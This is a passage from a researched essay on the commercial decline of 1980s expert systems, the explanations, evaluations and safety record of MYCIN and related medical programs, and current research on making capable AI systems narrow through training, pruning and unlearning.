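The 1985 forecast for expert systems in 1989 was $570 million. Vendors earned about a fifth of that by Harmon's estimate, and under two-fifths by Ovum's. The comparison is rough because Harmon counted only US tool vendors and left out the $20 million or more that he thought general software firms earned from expert systems. The tenfold shortfall Gill reports is easier to explain if the $4 billion, like the total in Gaines, covered all of AI and the special computers.

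Vendors' income was still growing in 1989, by about 19%. Harmon thought the weaker companies had mostly gone, declared that "the AI winter is over", and expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better. He was wrong about the vendors. In 2000 Gaines looked up the companies behind more than 60 shells on a list last updated in 1997, and found that most no longer existed and the survivors had generally moved into e-commerce.

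### Why Lisp machines lost their market

Lisp machines had processors designed to run the Lisp language efficiently and came with sophisticated programming tools. The main makers were Texas Instruments and two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated.

Their competitors were general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo. Senator points out that these had far more customers. Sun could spread the cost of each new design over all kinds of engineers and scientists, while Symbolics had to recover its costs from a small number of AI groups. The general-purpose workstations soon became fast enough and cost far less.

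Customers could switch to computers from IBM, Sun, Hewlett-Packard and others without giving up Lisp, because a company called Lucid sold a version that ran on them. Many customers then gave up Lisp too, because they wanted many employees to use a system at once on the mainframes they already ran. Vendors responded by rewriting their tools in C, a more widely used language.

Harmon estimated that Lisp workstations still made up about 20% of the hardware in use for expert systems, the same share as PCs running MS-DOS. But he thought customers had bought most of the workstations before 1989, so the makers' sales had almost stopped while their machines were still in use.

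The failure of the hardware is weak evidence about narrow software, because an expert system could move to a cheaper computer. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes NICAD, a program that Nokia's research centre developed for designing industrial plants. Its developers started on a Symbolics machine in the 1980s, rewrote it in C for Sun workstations, and later moved it to Windows. It was still on sale, under another name, when the paper was written.

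Another Nokia program, RFT, helped engineers design radio circuits. It never reached many users, partly because it was written in Lisp and needed an expensive workstation. So special hardware probably did limit how widely some systems spread, even when their rules were useful.

### Why shells were hard to sell

Senator notes that most of the cost of an expert system was in acquiring the knowledge. Vendors sold shells, which contained none, but customers wanted products that already contained knowledge of their own field.

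In *AI memories*, on the blog Software Memories, an analyst who followed the industry in the 1980s recalls, for example, that Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. When the analyst suggested building something more serious, the company said it didn't have the resources. Teknowledge had plenty of investors' money and the support of well-known Stanford professors, so its customers were unlikely to find building a more serious system easier.

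Customers also needed new staff. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in his *Communications of the ACM* column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that most companies struggled to build the skills the software required. Systems meant to replace scarce experts needed AI specialists to maintain them, and those specialists were also scarce. Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems in 1989. Few companies could afford that, particularly since the shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

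Haigh compares expert system shells with relational databases, which store records in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas, and start-ups with close ties to universities brought both to market. But the database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. This is probably because a company can use a database as soon as it loads the records it already has, while a shell isn't useful until someone has worked out what an expert knows.

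Low prices brought in buyers but not much money. The most popular PC shell, VP-Expert, had sold about 60,000 copies by early 1990, many of them to schools. At the full price of $249, those copies would have brought in about $15 million, and shops often sold it for much less. In 1989 vendors sold only about 237 mainframe tools, at roughly $93,000 each, but the total of around $22 million was more than three times what all the small PC tools earned.

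One solution was to sell shells with the knowledge already in them. Harmon reports that the early companies that tried to sell finished expert systems off the shelf had failed, although one, Syntelligence, was still trying. Tools for one kind of problem, such as planning maintenance, were growing quickly but from a very small base. Each of these products had fewer possible customers than a general shell, and the vendor rather than the customer had to pay for the knowledge.

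Many vendors therefore turned to consulting. Texas Instruments earned far more from expert-system consulting than from selling tools, and by 1990 Teknowledge and the Carnegie Group had in effect become software development firms. Consulting clients paid directly for the knowledge engineering, but the business was hard to expand because each new project needed more specialists.

Despite the industry's collapse, the best-known start-ups survived into the late 1990s or later. Teknowledge had revenues of about $12 million and some 50 employees in 2000, and closed between 2007 and 2010. The British firm Logica bought the Carnegie Group in 1998, and another company acquired Inference Corporation in 1999. Intellicorp lasted until 2019, when it sold its assets. Gensym did better than most, with revenues of $36 million around 2000 from AI products, including its shell, G2. Eli Lilly's fermentation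 system ran on G2.

Some of the largest reported gains went to companies that built systems for themselves. The analyst remembers a United Airlines speaker telling a small conference in 1984 that an in-house system for setting fares was bringing in over $100 million a year. The analyst assumed this was a slip of the tongue, though others took it seriously. If it was true, one airline gained about as much from one system as all the US tool vendors combined earned in 1989.

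### When governments stopped paying

Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that people could use more naturally, including by speaking or writing in ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a campaign for an American response. He warned that Japan could overtake the US in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain launched the Alvey programme, and European governments set up a joint programme called ESPRIT.

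The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military uses, including self-driving vehicles. According to Haigh, the programme was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers got faster. Faster computers could search thousands of rules more quickly, but they couldn't supply missing ones, such as the rule for cholera that MYCIN lacked.

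At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott, a Yale professor (not the John McDermott who built XCON), described a worst case for the next five years, which he presented as unlikely. The self-driving vehicles might fail, the Fifth Generation project might lead nowhere, the start-ups might go bankrupt, and researchers might rename their projects to avoid the word AI. Haigh thinks this had largely come true by the end of the decade.

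DARPA gave up on its vehicle at the end of 1987 and redirected its computing research towards high-speed numerical calculation, partly because of budget cuts. Speech recognition still made good progress, and the vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon provided a foundation for later projects. Japan's project wound down in the early 1990s without giving Japan the lead that Feigenbaum had feared.

The loss of this money probably hurt university research more than it hurt business use of expert systems. Harmon estimated that defence and other government agencies accounted for 24% of expert-system use, compared with 34% for manufacturing and 18% for finance. Tool vendors' total income also kept rising for at least two years after DARPA abandoned the vehicle. But government programmes had helped create the excitement that attracted investors, so their failure could have harmed companies that never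 received a grant.

### Was there an AI winter?

Historians have recently challenged parts of the "AI winter" story, mostly those about the 1970s. Many popular accounts describe a first winter from about 1974 to 1980. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh shows that membership of the main professional group for AI in the US rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. He suggests that a few prominent laboratories lost funding and that their members later wrote most of the histories.

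Haigh accepts that the later AI winter happened and describes it as a two-decade slump. In *Between the Booms*, he reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999, and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Investors stopped funding start-ups, and research grants became harder to get.

Even so, he found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Loss of faith in expert systems also made room for other approaches, including the neural networks that now dominate the field.

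Haigh also cites mentions of "expert systems" in books, which fell even faster than mentions of "artificial intelligence". This is weak evidence about how many systems were in use, because people changed what they called them. Harmon predicted in 1990 that almost everyone would be saying "knowledge-based systems" by the end of the year. He thought that name was more accurate because only a small minority of the programs had ever done an expert's job.

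Reports of working expert systems peaked after the vendors' business did. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers describing them appeared from 1986 onwards. Some of the systems were older than the papers, since publication takes time, but companies were clearly still putting expert systems into use while the vendors were in trouble.

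### What happened to the early systems

Gill's 1995 study is the best evidence on what became of individual systems. It began with a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, most of them built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill traced an important subset by telephone and collected details about each system, including what had happened to it by 1992.

About a third of the systems were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse, or their owners had abandoned them. Gill analysed the results both statistically and case by case, and concluded that failure to meet technical or economic goals didn't explain why so many systems were short-lived. Four problems of management seemed to matter most:

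- The intended users didn't accept the system.
- The company couldn't keep the people who had developed it.
- The change from developing the system to maintaining it went badly.
- The company's priorities changed.

A second paper by Gill, *Expert Systems Usage* (1996), tested whether a system's effect on its users' jobs was related to how long they kept using it. Research on job design suggests that people are more motivated when a change gives them more control over a task or makes the task less routine, and the results fitted that prediction. A program could therefore give good advice and still fall out of use because it made its users' jobs duller.

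These findings conflict with the usual explanation, which Senator repeats, that expert systems failed because they were brittle and expensive to maintain. The conflict over maintenance is smaller than it looks, because two of Gill's four causes, losing the developers and failing to organise maintenance, are themselves maintenance problems. Losing a developer does serious harm only if the system still needs changes that nobody else can easily make. A program like XCON, with about half its rules changing each year, would quickly have become useless without its maintainers.

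Gill's results suggest that upkeep was often affordable in principle. The systems had generally met their economic goals, but their owners hadn't arranged for anyone to maintain them. A company that relied on one enthusiastic developer could lose all of its expertise if that developer resigned.

The evidence against brittleness as a cause is stronger but indirect. A system can meet its technical goals and still fail on unusual cases, because its builders usually set those goals with ordinary cases in mind. Some users may also have rejected a system after it gave them absurd advice, which would fall under acceptance problems in Gill's list. Still, if brittleness had been the main reason these systems were abandoned, more of them should have missed their technical goals.

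The sample came from a catalogue of commercial applications, which was unlikely to include projects that failed before 1987, so the survival rate for all projects was probably below a third. The missing projects may also have included more technical failures. And the people interviewed by telephone may have been more willing to blame management than a system they had helped to build.

A survival rate of a third is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Companies regularly replace ordinary software when they change computers or reorganise. Gill's figure would be strong evidence against expert systems only if other new business programs of the mid-1980s had lasted much longer.

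### Eight systems at Nokia

The record of Nokia's research centre shows how these causes combined. Nurminen and colleagues helped develop eight systems there between 1986 and 1990, and later described what had happened to each:

| System | Task | Outcome by about 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | On sale from a spin-off company |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface still in use |
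| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Moved to a separate company in 1992 |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding information in technical documents | Still supplied with Nokia's equipment |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | Possibly still in use at a Finnish bank |

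DXCON is the clearest example of a system dropped because priorities changed. Engineers used it to configure several hundred orders, even though some operations took half an hour. Nokia stopped using it when fixed telephone exchanges became less important to the company.

CabCon's rules often couldn't produce a suitable design because customers needed so many kinds of cable. It also lacked a graphical interface, so engineers found its proposals awkward to correct by hand. RFT's developers wanted one part of the system to hold design rules collected from experienced engineers for others to use. They built a prototype fairly easily, but updating the rules became a problem.

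Users often preferred to stay in control. Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but people mostly moved the tasks around on the screen themselves because that gave them more flexibility. RFT hid the details of the engineers' other design tools, and some users found this confusing. In both programs the graphical display lasted better than the automation.

Nurminen and colleagues chose their most influential and widely used systems, so the table can't show how often expert systems survived. But it suggests that the technical and managerial explanations are both partly right. An engineer who finds it awkward to correct a program's proposals may stop using the program, and a survey could record this as either a technical fault or a lack of acceptance.

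A reader's comment on *AI memories* describes technical failures outside Nokia, in expert systems that diagnosed faults in computer networks in the mid-1990s. The best of them could process only a couple of updates a second, far too few for a real network, and they gave absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their rules. The commenter worked for a competitor that used a different method, so the comparison may be unfair, but MYCIN had similar faults.

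### Small systems that lasted

Most working expert systems were much smaller than XCON. The British consultancy Butler Cox (1987) found only a few successful large systems but many small ones that brought real benefits. Four years earlier it had advised clients to attempt only projects with a very high potential payoff. Harmon counted several hundred medium-sized or large systems in the US by 1990, and several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as running help desks and finding faults in equipment.

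DuPont is the usual example of a chemicals company that let employees build small systems for their own work. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a 1996 study of 130 expert systems there, most of which were very small and built by one person. Systems tended to succeed when they dealt with an important problem, and the characteristics of the developer and the shell also mattered. Neither the difficulty of the problem nor support from managers made a clear difference.

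The result on managers seems to conflict with Gill's, but the systems were different. An employee who writes a few dozen rules on a PC needs little money or permission. That employee is also the expert and the user, so there is no one to interview and no need for a separate maintenance team. A larger system needs staff from several departments. Another study in the same summary, of six mainly engineering systems, did find that support from managers mattered.

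A small system still depends on its author. When that person changes jobs, a colleague has to learn the rules or stop using them. Losing a small system matters less than losing XCON would have, because rewriting 50 rules may take only a few weeks.

British surveys were less favourable. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the systems in use were relatively simple, and hoped that companies would treat them as a step towards more significant ones. A later survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that organisations used the technology very little, and often for routine work. Small expert systems lasted, but they didn't grow into the large ones investors had paid for.

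### Rules inside ordinary software

The other systems that lasted are harder to spot because they are no longer called expert systems. Haigh writes that in the 1980s people used "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complex process with written rules. In the 1990s companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic" or "business rules". Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, and rules also became central to network security.

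Gaines describes the usual arrangement as three layers, with the user interface at the top, the rules in the middle, and the company's databases at the bottom. Suppose an insurer gives a discount to drivers who have made no claims for three years. When a customer asks for a quote, the program fetches the claims record from the database, the rules layer checks whether the discount applies, and the screen shows the price. The billing program uses the same rule, so if the insurer changes the period to five years, it only has to change the rule once.

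A business-rules program differs from MYCIN mainly in where its facts and rules come from. It takes its facts from a database instead of asking a person roughly fifty questions. Its rules often come from a manual, a tax code or a company's own policy, so nobody has to get them from an expert. MATIAS, the farm-loan system, had a few thousand rules, but most of the knowledge in them was already in documents about loan policies and regulations.

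Rules of this kind are also more likely to be right than medical rules, which can be wrong about a disease, because an insurer decides for itself who gets a discount. Its rule can still produce an unfair or unintended result in an unusual case. Someone also has to update it when the policy changes, and MATIAS's builders had the usual difficulties checking and maintaining so many rules. But the builders of such a system can largely leave the hardest part of knowledge acquisition, finding out what the rule should be, to others.

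The shell vendor Neuron Data is one example of the change. It sold a tool called Nexpert in the 1980s. By 2000 it had renamed itself Blaze Software and was using its knowledge-modelling tools to support business rules. The credit-scoring company Fair Isaac eventually acquired the business.

Gaines calls this pattern the Michie effect, after Donald Michie, who observed that people stop calling a technique intelligent once they understand how it works. It makes the failure of expert systems look larger than it was, because people tend not to count the successes that now have another name. Still, these successes fall short of the original ambition, because a rule that applies an insurer's discount, though useful, doesn't replace a specialist's judgment.

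### What replaced the rest

Companies that gave up an expert system mostly went back to conventional software and their own staff. Senator offers two reasons. First, many expert systems automated only a small part of a professional's work, such as diagnosis for a doctor, so even a good one saved little time. Second, many people in a large organisation may work on the same transaction, such as an airline booking, over several days. A database that keeps the booking consistent is then more important than a program that gives advice about it.

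People met some of their need for expertise in other ways. Gaines notes that by 2000 a large industry offered online training in scarce skills, and the web and email had made it much easier to find a human expert or read what one had written.

Other kinds of narrow AI took over some tasks. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language processing by about 1992, and banks began using neural networks to read cheques a few years later. Nobody could buy a general AI system in the 1990s, so no company abandoned an expert system for one.

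## Did a narrow scope make expert systems safe?

An expert system could fail commercially and still be safe, so its safety needs separate evidence. MYCIN's limited access and autonomy ruled out some kinds of harm, since it could not order a drug and a physician decided whether to follow its advice. Its "goals" were questions to answer during the consultation, such as which organism was causing the infection, and it pursued no goals after the session ended. It could also print the rules behind its questions and conclusions.

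Only part of this protection came from the narrow domain. A program that covered all of medicine could also have been limited to giving advice, and MYCIN could print its reasoning because its builders had written its knowledge as rules. The main remaining danger was that a physician would follow bad advice. The builders relied on the physician's judgment and the printed reasoning to catch it.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

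During a consultation MYCIN kept a record called a history tree, with an entry for each question it was trying to settle and the rules it had tried. The command WHY moved up the tree to the purpose of a question, and HOW moved down to the evidence for a fact. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a session in which the program wants to know whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician uses the two commands four times:

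1. The first WHY brings up a rule. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
2. A second WHY shows that the program needs the family to work out which organism it is, and brings up the rule for that step.
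3. HOW, applied to the point about oxygen, shows that one rule gave 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it.
4. HOW, applied to "gram-negative", produces the reply "You said so" and the number of the question that the physician had answered.

MYCIN's explanations could help a physician trace a strange conclusion back to a mistyped laboratory result. The physician could also ask why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion. The program then looked for rules that could have led to that conclusion and reported why they had not done so. These explanations were accurate in one important sense, because they showed the rules the program had used.

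### Why the printed rules were not a full explanation

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, found the limits of these explanations when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, as Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. That reason was not in the knowledge base, so MYCIN could show the rule but not justify it.

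A physician needs to know the reason for a rule when a case calls for an exception. From the rule against giving children tetracycline, a physician can't tell whether breaking it would stain a child's teeth or kill the child. If tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a particular child, a physician who knew the reason for the rule would probably accept the damage to the teeth.

Conditions with different purposes also looked the same in print. One rule applied to alcoholic patients over 17. The builders assumed that children aren't alcoholics, and they added the age condition so that MYCIN wouldn't ask about alcoholism when the patient was a child. A student reading the rule could easily take the age for medical evidence. The order of the questions could also mislead, because MYCIN tried the rules on each topic in the order people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before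 steroids for no medical reason.

Clancey describes a program that better explained MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to the site, multiply and cause symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weaker. This explanation makes the rule much easier to judge, but the program needed medical knowledge that the original rules left out.

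Better justifications would not have solved the problem of missing rules. In McCarthy's cholera example, MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands would have shown the physician sensible rules about killing the bacterium, but no rule about treating the diarrhoea, because MYCIN had none.

### Why approving each rule was not enough

An expert could approve every rule and still not know what the rules would do together. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, mentions that two rules that each support the same organism at 0.1 would not raise it past the program's threshold of 0.2. MYCIN's formula combines them to 0.19. A third rule at 0.1 raises the total to 0.27, so the program considers an organism it would otherwise have ignored. An expert who reviewed only the third rule would see very weak evidence.

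Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a program for finding faults in the rules of ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system that advised on chemotherapy. It looked for four faults:

- two rules that gave different answers in the same situation
- two rules that gave the same answer in the same situation
- a rule that merely repeated a more general one with extra conditions
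- a situation that no rule covered

In their example, the dose of one drug depended on whether it had to be reduced because of the patient's blood counts, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. These three yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. The checker listed all eight and found that two had no rule. It also found a pair of conflicting rules and a pair of redundant ones.

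This kind of check quickly gets harder as conditions are added, since twenty yes-or-no conditions produce over a million combinations. ONCOCIN's tables stayed manageable because the checker examined the rules for each decision separately, and each set of rules used only a few conditions. ONCOCIN's facts were also certain, and the first rule to succeed determined the conclusion. In MYCIN, several uncertain rules could contribute to the same conclusion, so the situations didn't separate as neatly.

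*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a similar program, CHECK, which also looked for rules that depended on each other in a circle and for conditions that the expert system could never reach. None of these checks can show that a dose is medically right. Builders had to run cases to test that, and Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee a knowledge base free of errors.

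MYCIN was more robust than the arithmetic above might suggest. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by its builders, reports an experiment in which rounding the certainty factors to coarser scales barely changed the program's advice on a set of meningitis cases. But the experiment altered only these numbers, so it couldn't reveal a missing or mistaken rule.

### MYCIN against the physicians

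In the Stanford group's first two evaluations, specialists judged MYCIN's advice on bacterial infections of the blood. The approval rate was about 75% both times, which disappointed the builders, who had wanted at least 90%. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer's advice, and nobody had measured how often they would approve of one another's.

The third evaluation, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), fixed both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's meningitis rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written summaries that MYCIN received. MYCIN's advice and the treatment each patient had actually received brought the total to ten recommendations per case.

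Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 recommendations without knowing who had made them, or that a computer was involved:

| Source of the recommendation | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 1 of 10 |
| All five Stanford specialists | 55.5% | 2 of 50 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
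| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

A rating of "unacceptable" didn't necessarily mean the treatment would have failed. MYCIN recommended penicillin for one patient with meningococcal meningitis, and so did four of the eight raters. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism, so they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable cause, but they often prescribed more drugs than the patient needed.

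The trial is good evidence that MYCIN could match specialists on hard cases within its field. It doesn't show that MYCIN was better, because it led the best-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The raters were also an uncertain standard. *The Problem of Evaluation* later found that any two of them disagreed roughly four times in ten about whether a recommendation was acceptable.

The trial is much weaker evidence of safety. A program that missed a treatable cause in one hard case out of ten would still have about a 35% chance of missing none in ten such cases (0.9 to the power of 10). Yu and colleagues say that several hundred other cases confirmed MYCIN's competence, but those tests were not part of the blinded comparison. Every patient in the trial had meningitis, so the trial also couldn't show what MYCIN would do with a patient outside its field.

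### Four commercial programs in 1994

Later diagnostic programs covered much more of medicine. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, which were all commercially available for internal medicine. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case using the developer's vocabulary for that program, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

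The share of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses each program suggested were relevant, so a list of ten would contain about two to four worth considering. The programs also suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts thought reasonable. But each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts found relevant but hadn't thought of. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), an editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave the programs a C.

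These scores aren't comparable with MYCIN's, because the tasks and measures differed. But they show how much such programs could depend on their users. Berner and colleagues concluded that the users should be physicians who can pick out the relevant information and ignore the rest.

### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely, despite its score. Its builders decided against even a trial on the wards because they expected physicians to reject it. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the computer was busy. The physician had to find a free terminal and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

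Other reasons were that two of the MYCIN project's infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the medical knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on a better design. Active work on MYCIN ended in late 1978. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date, so a hospital that had kept the tested version would have been getting old advice.

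ONCOCIN, which Stanford's cancer clinic began using on a limited scale in May 1981, avoided some of these problems. Physicians entered data on a screen that looked like the paper form they already filled in, and a session took five to seven minutes. They could accept or change the treatment the program recommended.

### Could a physician catch the mistakes?

Over-reliance means accepting a program's advice without checking it enough, including when the advice is wrong. MYCIN's evaluations can't show how common this would have been, because the raters judged recommendations on paper and no physician used the program to treat a patient.

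The trial does suggest why the problem would have been hard to avoid. The people who gained most from trusting MYCIN were also the least able to tell when not to trust it. Yu and colleagues thought the program would be valuable to physicians with little experience of a particular infection. On the ten test cases, the medical student would have done better by copying MYCIN than by choosing alone, but the student would have struggled to notice a dangerous recommendation on a case like McCarthy's cholera patient.

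Explanations might have made physicians trust the program more without making them better at catching its mistakes. Physicians surveyed by the Stanford group rated the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for a medical advice program. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, adds that a physician who acts without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent. But seeing a sound rule on the screen can lead a physician to think that incomplete advice is well supported.

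The ONCOCIN group tried having the physician enter a treatment plan before the program gave any advice. The program flagged the plan only if it rated it significantly worse than its own. This should reduce copying, because the physician has to think about the case first, but a physician could still give up a good plan that was wrongly flagged.

Frequent false alarms create the opposite problem, because staff may learn to ignore the alerts and miss real cases. In the 2026 study of Epic's updated sepsis model, most flagged patients at each of the four health systems did not have sepsis. The study measured the model's accuracy, not how staff responded, so it doesn't settle whether the human check worked.

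### The thin record on harm

None of these evaluations reports that an expert system's advice injured a patient, but this is very weak evidence of safety because MYCIN never advised on routine care and the 1994 comparison used written cases. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) gave 108 physicians a diagnostic program to use, but again on written cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

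In the early 1980s, MYCIN's builders listed nine steps between designing an expert system and releasing it. The fourth was a formal test of the system's decisions, and they knew of only a few systems that had reached it. The fifth was a test with the intended users in their own workplace, which essentially no expert system had formally undergone.

Harm could also have gone unnoticed. If a physician accepted a bad recommendation, the patient's chart might show only the physician's decision. The pathology laboratories described earlier sent out millions of reports without a manual check, but the published total doesn't include an error rate. Mistakes by many other expert systems, such as XCON, mainly wasted time and money.

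The record is therefore too thin to show either that expert systems were safe or that they did much damage. It is even weaker evidence about the catastrophes that today's proposals for scoped AI are meant to prevent, in which a very capable system pursues its own goals. MYCIN could not have caused such a catastrophe even with access to the pharmacy's computer, because it had no goals of its own and was not capable enough.

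## Can a capable AI system be made narrow today?

MYCIN was narrow because its builders gave it a few hundred rules about infections and little else, and they could find out what it covered by reading the rules. Today's most capable systems are already broad when they finish training. A developer who wants a narrow one has to prevent that breadth during training, remove it afterward, or restrict what people can do with the system.

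| Route | What the developer does | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | Trains a new model only on data about one task | Ability |
| Data filtering | Leaves chosen subjects out of otherwise broad training data | Ability in those subjects |
| Pruning | Deletes parts of a general model that the task doesn't seem to need | Ability, if the unwanted skills go too |
| Distillation | Trains a small new model to imitate a general one on the chosen task | Ability |
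| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose a chosen skill | Ability, though often only on the surface |
| Restrictions on use | Adds instructions, refusals or filters to a general model | Use |

### Training on narrow data alone

Narrow training is enough for many tasks. Epic's sepsis model learned from patient records. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), the MIT researchers Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a large body of text first. But they also observe that the strongest systems for mathematics and programming are general models, and that most specialised models are general ones with some extra training. They asked whether learning a narrow skill can require broad training.

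They tested this on an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. Parity means whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The network receives some control bits, which show which subtasks are switched on, followed by a longer row of task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of task bits to count, and the network has to discover which ones they are. A small version with two subtasks of three bits each looks like this:

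| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100110 | 100 | Odd |
| 01 | 100110 | 110 | Even |
| 11 | 100110 | 100110 | Odd |

In the last row, both subtasks are on, so the network has to count the 1s in both sets together. Michaud and colleagues call this a composite task.

Their main experiment had four subtasks of four bits each, hidden among 64 task bits, so the composite task required the parity of 16 bits. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four subtasks and the composite, and another 40 on the composite alone. Given up to two billion examples, 27 of the 40 networks trained on the mixture learned the composite task, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite alone learned it, although they had seen at least as many composite examples.

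The reason is that a network that computes parity from only 15 of the 16 relevant bits is right half the time, the same as guessing, so training on the composite alone gives it almost no sign that it is getting closer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that also trains on the subtasks can find each set of four separately and then combine the four answers.

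Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task much more slowly, but 19 of 40 did learn it. That is still far better than none, so the two-stage computation can't be the only benefit of the broader training.

They call the task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear how strong such effects are in real work. Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge of it is worthless. A program that recognises half of all lung diseases is already useful, and further training can build on what it knows. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can depend on broad training, but not whether medicine or law contains many such skills.

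### Cutting a general model down

A developer could instead train a model broadly and then remove what the task doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill used its own neurons, the basic computing units of a network. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks and deleting the neurons that mattered least to one family. The two skills often shared neurons. Even when the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training could often restore part of the unwanted one. The amount restored depended on the network's random starting point.

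Extra training before the pruning solved this problem in the parity networks. It included a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero unless the wanted task needed them. The researchers could then prune more heavily and could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

They also compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch on two more realistic tasks. The first was recognising only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten numbers. Pruning a general digit-reading network reached 97% accuracy with smaller networks and fewer examples than the other methods. The second task was predicting Python code. They pruned a version of Meta's Llama with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and retrained it briefly on Python. For a given size and amount of data, it did better than new models trained on Python alone or distilled from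 a larger Llama. The comparison favours pruning because it leaves out the cost of training the general model, which Meta had already paid.

After retraining, models that had lost random parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts least relevant to Python, which suggests that the Python skill was spread widely through the models. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so although the models were clearly smaller, nobody knows how much narrower they were.

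Other skills may be easier to isolate. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some skills depend on a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, and that switching off those heads removes the skills. How widely a skill is spread through a network probably depends on the skill and on which parts of the network researchers examine.

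Michaud and colleagues connect this to an older question about intelligence. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, it should be possible to extract the ones a task needs. A narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build, however, if the general model's competence comes from a single general method. Feigenbaum's view that expert performance comes mainly from specific knowledge would support the first possibility, but he was describing programs whose knowledge people had written down in separate pieces.

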